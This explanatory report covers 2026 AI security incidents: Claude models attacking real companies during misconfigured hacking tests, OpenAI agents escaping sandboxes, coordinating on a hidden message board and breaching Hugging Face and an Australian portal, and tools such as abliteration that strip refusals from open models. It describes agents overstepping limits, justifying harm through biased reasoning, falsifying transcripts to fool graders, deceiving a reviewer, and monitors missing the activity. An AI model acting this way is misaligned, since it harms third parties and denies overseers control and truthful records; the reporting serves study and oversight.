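Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but only after someone told it about the group. It could have noticed the group sooner, since every request went through its servers. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in the Verge analysis, pointed out that the company could "log and track model use".

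At least some of that logging was off, because a setting meant only for internal work stopped Anthropic from recording flagged conversations for review. From May 2025 to April 2026, the same setting turned off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers on the platforms that the contractors used. These classifiers are separate programs that check a model's conversations and block help with such weapons. The unauthorised users therefore had access to Mythos without its usual biological safeguards. Another wrong setting led to the incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

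About 50,000 people had access to the unprotected platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used a Claude model to search them for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

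This is fairly reassuring about the past, though it relies on an AI model having picked the right transcripts. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

### What changes if the weights get out

The evidence that the weights stayed inside Anthropic differs by case. Thousands of people have the leaked Claude Code files and can see what is in them. The debugging file was about 60 megabytes, far too small to hold a large model's weights. For Mythos, the public has to rely on Anthropic's statement that nobody took the weights, which is plausible because an access key does not let its holder download the model.

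In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that researchers at the firm Cathedral had used an AI agent to find a way into its internal systems in less than 12 hours. They saw some sales, personnel and IT data. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached source code or weights, and that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

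If the Discord group had obtained the weights of Mythos, cancelling a key would not have ended the group's access. Its members could have looked for software flaws without Anthropic seeing their requests, removed the model's safeguards, or given copies to people with worse intentions. Running such a large model takes expensive hardware, which would have kept many people from using it at first, but volunteers might have found ways to shrink it, as they did with LLaMA.

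Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could also withdraw Mythos from people it had approved. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic pulled Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, on 12 June after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. According to the article's headline, 200 firms kept their access to Mythos, so Anthropic could evidently choose whom to cut off. If the weights had already been on computers abroad, the order would not have stopped anyone there from using them.

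## Claude on the open internet through a misconfigured test

During Anthropic's tests between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of several real organisations. The test machines that the models controlled were connected to the internet, but Anthropic thought they were not. Nobody had stolen a key or leaked a file.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way of measuring hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for several developers, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. It had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products, to see what the models could do without them.

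Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a sealed test, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs, each one a model's complete attempt at an exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported three incidents across six runs, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

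### The first three incidents

In one exercise, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. The model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

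Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was meant for the fictional company's computers. It was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them, so the package probably did much less damage than 15 infections normally would. But one firm's scanner exposed login details, which the model used to get into that firm's database.

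The third incident involved an unreleased Anthropic research model. When the machine it was attacking shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing a second package, and Opus 4.7 lost access to the website it was attacking. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stepped in to stop any of the attacks.

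### The fourth incident and the wider search

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some from runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One, from January, showed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, bringing the total across the four incidents to seven runs.

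The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried the command seven more times during the run. It also gained administrator access to an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information. No one noticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding those four again is some evidence that the method works, but it doesn't rule out that the search missed unusual cases.

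Models under test had also done less serious things on real websites. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), they filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department and sent a made-up homicide report to Philadelphia authorities. Nineteen of the applications date from August, after Anthropic had found the first break-ins.

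### Who left the connection open

Anthropic and Irregular have described the error in slightly different ways. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that arose from "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The source said the tests typically had internet access, and that it was unclear how each side expected them to run. If so, Irregular may have been working much as usual, and the worst mistake may have been telling the models they were offline.

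However, Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that the model in Google's test was not supposed to have internet access. An incorrect setting is therefore probably the better description of what happened on the machines, and the misunderstanding would help explain why neither company checked that setting.

Either of them could have. In its July report, Anthropic listed what both had failed to do well enough: test every route to the internet beforehand, watch the logs as the tests ran, and read the transcripts afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was more critical of itself, admitting that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that work had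 not covered tests run by outsiders.

Anthropic was also responsible for the instructions. They contained a false statement about the internet and didn't limit which systems the models could attack.

### What Anthropic judged misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. The models had kept describing their surroundings as simulated, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

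It now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions in the original session.

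Anthropic also reran the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the registry was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the registry might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package there. So Mythos 5 avoided a target when told plainly that it was real, but gave far too little weight to weaker evidence.

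Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the right name and the model could reach it. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the people running the test cut it to zero. A sentence in the original instructions about which targets were permitted would therefore probably have prevented the attack on this company, even with the connection open.

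The research model looks less reassuring now than it did in July, when Anthropic cited its decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When the company reran the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome seems to have been partly luck. But when Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

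The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out. That correctly explains how the models got online, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the machines would have prevented all of the incidents. But the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a company it knew was real.

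### No sign of concealment

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, no coordination between them, and no goal beyond the assigned task. None of the models tried to copy itself elsewhere. The company had the full record of each session, so this is fairly good evidence about what the models did.

It is weaker evidence about how candid they were. When researchers paused Mythos 5's session and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also gave some hints of unwritten doubts, but Anthropic considered those results inconclusive.

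The finding also covers only these four incidents, and Mythos 5 could evidently be deceptive in a different test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested it and other models with internet access deliberately enabled. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes the institute's report that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 denied that its code contained malware and used a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for it.

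Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it has agreed to let METR carry out an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Test environments now have no internet access by default, and testers are expected to verify this before every evaluation. They are also expected to check that the exercise can be solved, since three of the four incidents began after a model could not reach or break into its intended target.

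Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first is an instruction that still applies if someone has left the connection open, while the second is a claim, and a model that finds it to be false has no instruction to follow.

The company also built a monitor that checks a model's actions during a test. If the model tries to get out of the test environment, or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says this monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, itself a Claude model, to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged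 about half when the reasoning was removed.

Anthropic also regrets training the released version of Mythos 5 without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had made a version with those exercises, but employees found one trained without them much more usable, and the company released that one. It now thinks that leaving the exercises out probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than its successors.

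In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models did better, but Mythos 5.1 still did so in 33% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Both acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to say what they would do to a real company.

### Meta, Google and the same fault

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Mann reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

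OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the incident in which its agents broke out of their isolation. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that models described as offline had reached the internet during a test. One of them had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about the incidents, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May while taking one of Irregular's tests. According to Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, the model stopped each time it realised the company was real (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). If so, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did, but this is Google's own account, whereas Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying run.

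Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July, so Google knew about seven weeks before the public did. According to the Journal's report, which Willison quotes, Google's reason for staying silent was that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion immediately. That is a poor reason when three other developers had already disclosed the same problem.

The cause appears to have been the same in every case. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular's spokesperson described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The spokesperson later told Sabin that Google's incident involved the same problems. Irregular had little to gain by exaggerating its own part, and the developers' accounts agree with its account. In August, Irregular would not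 say whether any other clients were affected.

These incidents count as roughly one mistake in any estimate of how often companies misconfigure tests, because all four developers used the same testing company. They are better evidence about the models. Systems from all four developers attacked real companies when they had the chance, so the problem was not peculiar to Claude.

In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations by testing partners unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The letter refers to the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access, but that description fits only OpenAI's agents, going by Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Checking the connection before each test would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it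 would not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used.

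## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Their test machines had no open connection to the internet, unlike those in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, so the agents had to find a way out. Hundreds of them worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

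### From a missing file to a message board

The trouble started in May and June, while OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One of these models, which OpenAI never intended to release, later carried out most of the attack.

Some of the training tasks had mistakenly been set up so that agents couldn't complete them. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online through a shared internal service that supplied software to the agents. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, and they gradually came to use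 the service as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using tips from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the shared service, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Staff investigated and found signs that someone had taken control of it, so they rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. They blocked the flaw they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

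### Three days inside Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the period from 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never joined in. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

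On 10 July, an agent found 14 working login keys that belonged to Hugging Face users and were visible on the internet. It posted them on the board. The next day, agents used stolen keys and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from one foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to other Hugging Face systems, including its internal messaging.

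Most of the agents on the board joined in quickly. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined. Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real systems. When a different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

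The agents broke out of their isolation and, in places, defeated the record-keeping meant to document their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. All of these were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

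The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks therefore looked for a way to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the grader worked.

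OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

In its technical report, OpenAI described the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents' more important motive was to learn about the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This explanation fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. When agents wrote about falsifying their transcripts, they said in every case the investigators saw that they aimed to deceive the automated grader, not people.

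The cooperation is harder to explain as plain score-seeking, because some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest of the name), handed out hundreds of assignments. It often told long-running agents to recruit agents that had little time left for their own tasks. The recruits ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but might teach the rest how to cheat. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way.

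OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. Training had also directly rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. In the July tests, the agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longest were also more likely to end up on the message board.

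### Why nobody stopped them sooner

OpenAI had a monitoring system that could probably have caught this, but it wasn't running on these tests. The system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, called its chain of thought, and looks for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI used it on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses on its public products, such as a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

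OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In late May, about two weeks after the first note, people at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and getting online. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and the responders let the test continue. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early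 signals identified in our report should have triggered an earlier response".

The missing monitor explains why OpenAI didn't see the July attack as it happened, but not why the company restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after finding that someone had taken over part of its research systems. The failure to connect the earlier warnings is a better explanation for the restart.

### How the episode ended

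OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model in its response, cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew who was behind the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected any of OpenAI's data.

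Meanwhile, agents were getting further into OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert on 19 July finally led to their discovery, but staff started shutting down the tests only about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents stole more keys and gained full control of a group of research machines. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned task.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys after the attack, and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July. This timeline is consistent with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI had failed to notice for a week.

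By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). On 5 August, its researchers revealed that agents had breached the company's own test systems weeks before they attacked Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigation came out. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

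### How far the outside investigation went

OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spent six days on site in total. The additional visits increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. The investigators estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

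The investigators had much less control over what they could examine. OpenAI set the period they covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The investigators did not examine the training incidents in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response. Their findings are therefore good independent evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face, but provide almost none about why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

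OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked the removal. One marked removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which would have helped in judging whether the same thing could happen again. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, and they could not run the research model themselves.

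The investigators' most serious caveat concerns their analysis. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying. In one case, they failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

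They also disclosed that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected decisions during drafting. They stand by their findings, but it seems sensible to rely more on their counts and quotations than on the tone of their remarks about OpenAI's openness.

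### Whether the weights could have left

In its August reports, OpenAI did not say whether the agents could have reached any model's weights, but it did describe how it secured the research model's weights afterwards. By 23 July, it had locked them down and reported shutting down every version of the model, though it found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps make a later theft harder, but they are not evidence about what happened before 23 July.

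There are good reasons to think that no copy of the model's weights left OpenAI. OpenAI says the machines the agents took over on 19 July supported its sandboxes, and companies usually keep weights elsewhere. Moving the weights would probably also have taken the agents considerable effort because of their size. The largest file whose size OpenAI gave in its account of the agents' downloads was 731 megabytes, and the uncompressed weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open would be more than 2,000 times as large. This comparison is rough because OpenAI hasn't said how large its research model is. Copying the weights also wouldn't have helped the agents pass ExploitGym.

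None of this rules out that a copy got out. On 19 July, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. OpenAI named a few of these, including keys to its security monitoring software, but didn't say whether any gave access to the storage that held weights. It listed tighter control over access to weights as an improvement, without explaining what had been wrong with the old controls.

No outside investigator has publicly reported on this period. The METR and Redwood Research study stopped at 13 July, six days before the agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues noted that by 19 July the agents probably had enough access to change or delete messages on the board. Records from machines the agents controlled would therefore be weak evidence that they had taken nothing.

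Online critics reasonably wanted OpenAI to show that no copy of the weights had left. The company could state where the weights were stored and whether any of the stolen keys would have opened that storage. An outside investigator could then use records from systems the agents never controlled to check who accessed the storage and how much data left it. Until OpenAI publishes such evidence, a leak of the weights seems unlikely, but the company has not ruled it out.

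### The breach OpenAI found in August

After July, OpenAI searched its older training and test records and found further incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported in September that the company had acknowledged dozens more, and California later put the number at over 80 in its lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. That may be true, but in some of the other incidents, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

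The most serious known case involving a government happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a Services Australia portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the agents had not accessed individuals' medical records.

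OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives these dates, citing OpenAI and remarks by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that TechCrunch reported. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the same sequence of months and notes that OpenAI used a general email address.

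Poor detection caused about two months of the delay. For the last four weeks, OpenAI knew about the breach but chose to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian side was also slow. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that someone at Services Australia read the email on 11 September, but that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

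Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

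OpenAI had also been slow to disclose another incident, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' claim was about executives. It argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

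### The agent that took two and a half hours to stop

On 18 August, after a two-week pause in training, OpenAI announced new security and monitoring measures. On 20 September, an agent again got out of its training sandbox, which had no internet access. It was working on an information-search task and found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

This time the monitoring worked. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

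In August, OpenAI had said that staff who received one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The agent seems to have done little harm by questioning a chatbot, but the agents inside Hugging Face had gone from their first foothold to administrator access in less than 13 hours.

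OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September, five days after it happened and much sooner than in the Australian case. It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn noted that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since its August improvements, which had evidently not been enough. There may have been another incident that weekend. Transluce, an independent AI research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

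## Individuals who publish models without safeguards

Many AI systems are in circulation because one person chose to publish them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend their test agents to reach other people's computers. Usually that person has altered a model somebody else built. GPT-4chan, from June 2022, was an early case that drew wide attention.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, a freely available language model, on posts from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. The AI Incident Database's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) puts the training data at 3.3 million threads, and *Automated Trolling* puts it at more than 134 million posts, or about 40 per thread.

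Kilcher then used bots to post the model's output on the same board, without telling anyone what they were. The bots made 15,000 posts in a day, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, and users took several days to realise that they were arguing with a program. Kilcher said the bots had written more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, with a warning that the model was "quite vile". People had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, blocked access, Fortune (2022) reported. The company had at first removed only the box for trying the model in a browser. It then tried to limit access to researchers, but gave up because it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would work, according to a statement quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. Eight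 months later, Meta tried to limit LLaMA to researchers, but the weights leaked after about a week.

On 21 June, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich circulated an open letter condemning Kilcher's actions. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it, according to The Gradient. The letter called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and noted that the board had links to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, who opposed releasing the model without restrictions but thought a mass condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

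Kilcher replied to a critic that he had asked twice for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm. He also thought the model was scientifically interesting because it gave more truthful answers than its predecessors on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Fortune reported that he defended the experiment by saying it had started a discussion about people and bots.

Asking critics of the upload to name a victim was a fair challenge, since 4chan's users were already writing millions of posts like these. It was a poor answer to the complaint about the bots, because the board's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Kilcher could switch the bots off at any time, but he could not control the thousand or so downloaded copies of the model.

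### Why refusals are easy to remove

GPT-J had no safety training and continued whatever text it received, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove. Companies that release chat models now usually train them to decline harmful requests, so people who want an uncensored model have to undo that training.

They can do this cheaply because a model gains its knowledge before it learns to refuse requests. In the long and expensive part of training, it learns language, facts and skills from an enormous amount of text. The maker then trains it for a much shorter time to act as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests. This second stage affects when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, so someone who reverses this training doesn't need to teach the model about explosives or malware.

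One way to remove a model's safeguards is to fine-tune it further. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. The other common way, abliteration, involves no new training. A running model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and in 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that one pattern in those numbers largely determines whether the model refuses a request. Anyone who has the weights can edit them so that the pattern no longer forms.

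A downloaded model doesn't include the filters that a company runs on its own servers. Researchers are working on safeguards that would keep working after someone alters the model.

These changes make models much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj found that 20 altered models complied with 80% of such requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as models five times their size. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, where 84 uncensored models complied 69% of the time and 22 ordinary ones 23%. These figures measure only whether the models answer, and a small model may give instructions that don't work.

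Until late 2025, abliteration took some understanding of how models work inside. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a free program that automates it and can finish in a few minutes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed survey so far, found that uploads of newly altered models to Hugging Face rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 a month afterwards.

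Heretic doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs could link only a little over half of the newer models to it. That leaves roughly 150 a month that people made with other tools or didn't label, which is still well above the earlier average.

### Counting models, uploaders and downloads

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), which carries an NPR report, puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

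Other counts are higher, mostly because they include more copies. 10a Labs found 12,360 relevant pages on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. These included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed versions that let people run the models on ordinary computers. The rest were blends of several models and sets of training data. Lin and colleagues had earlier identified 11,598 uncensored models, but about three-quarters were compressed versions, which leaves around 3,000. The two studies used different methods and covered different periods, so a few thousand distinct models by early 2026 seems a reasonable estimate.

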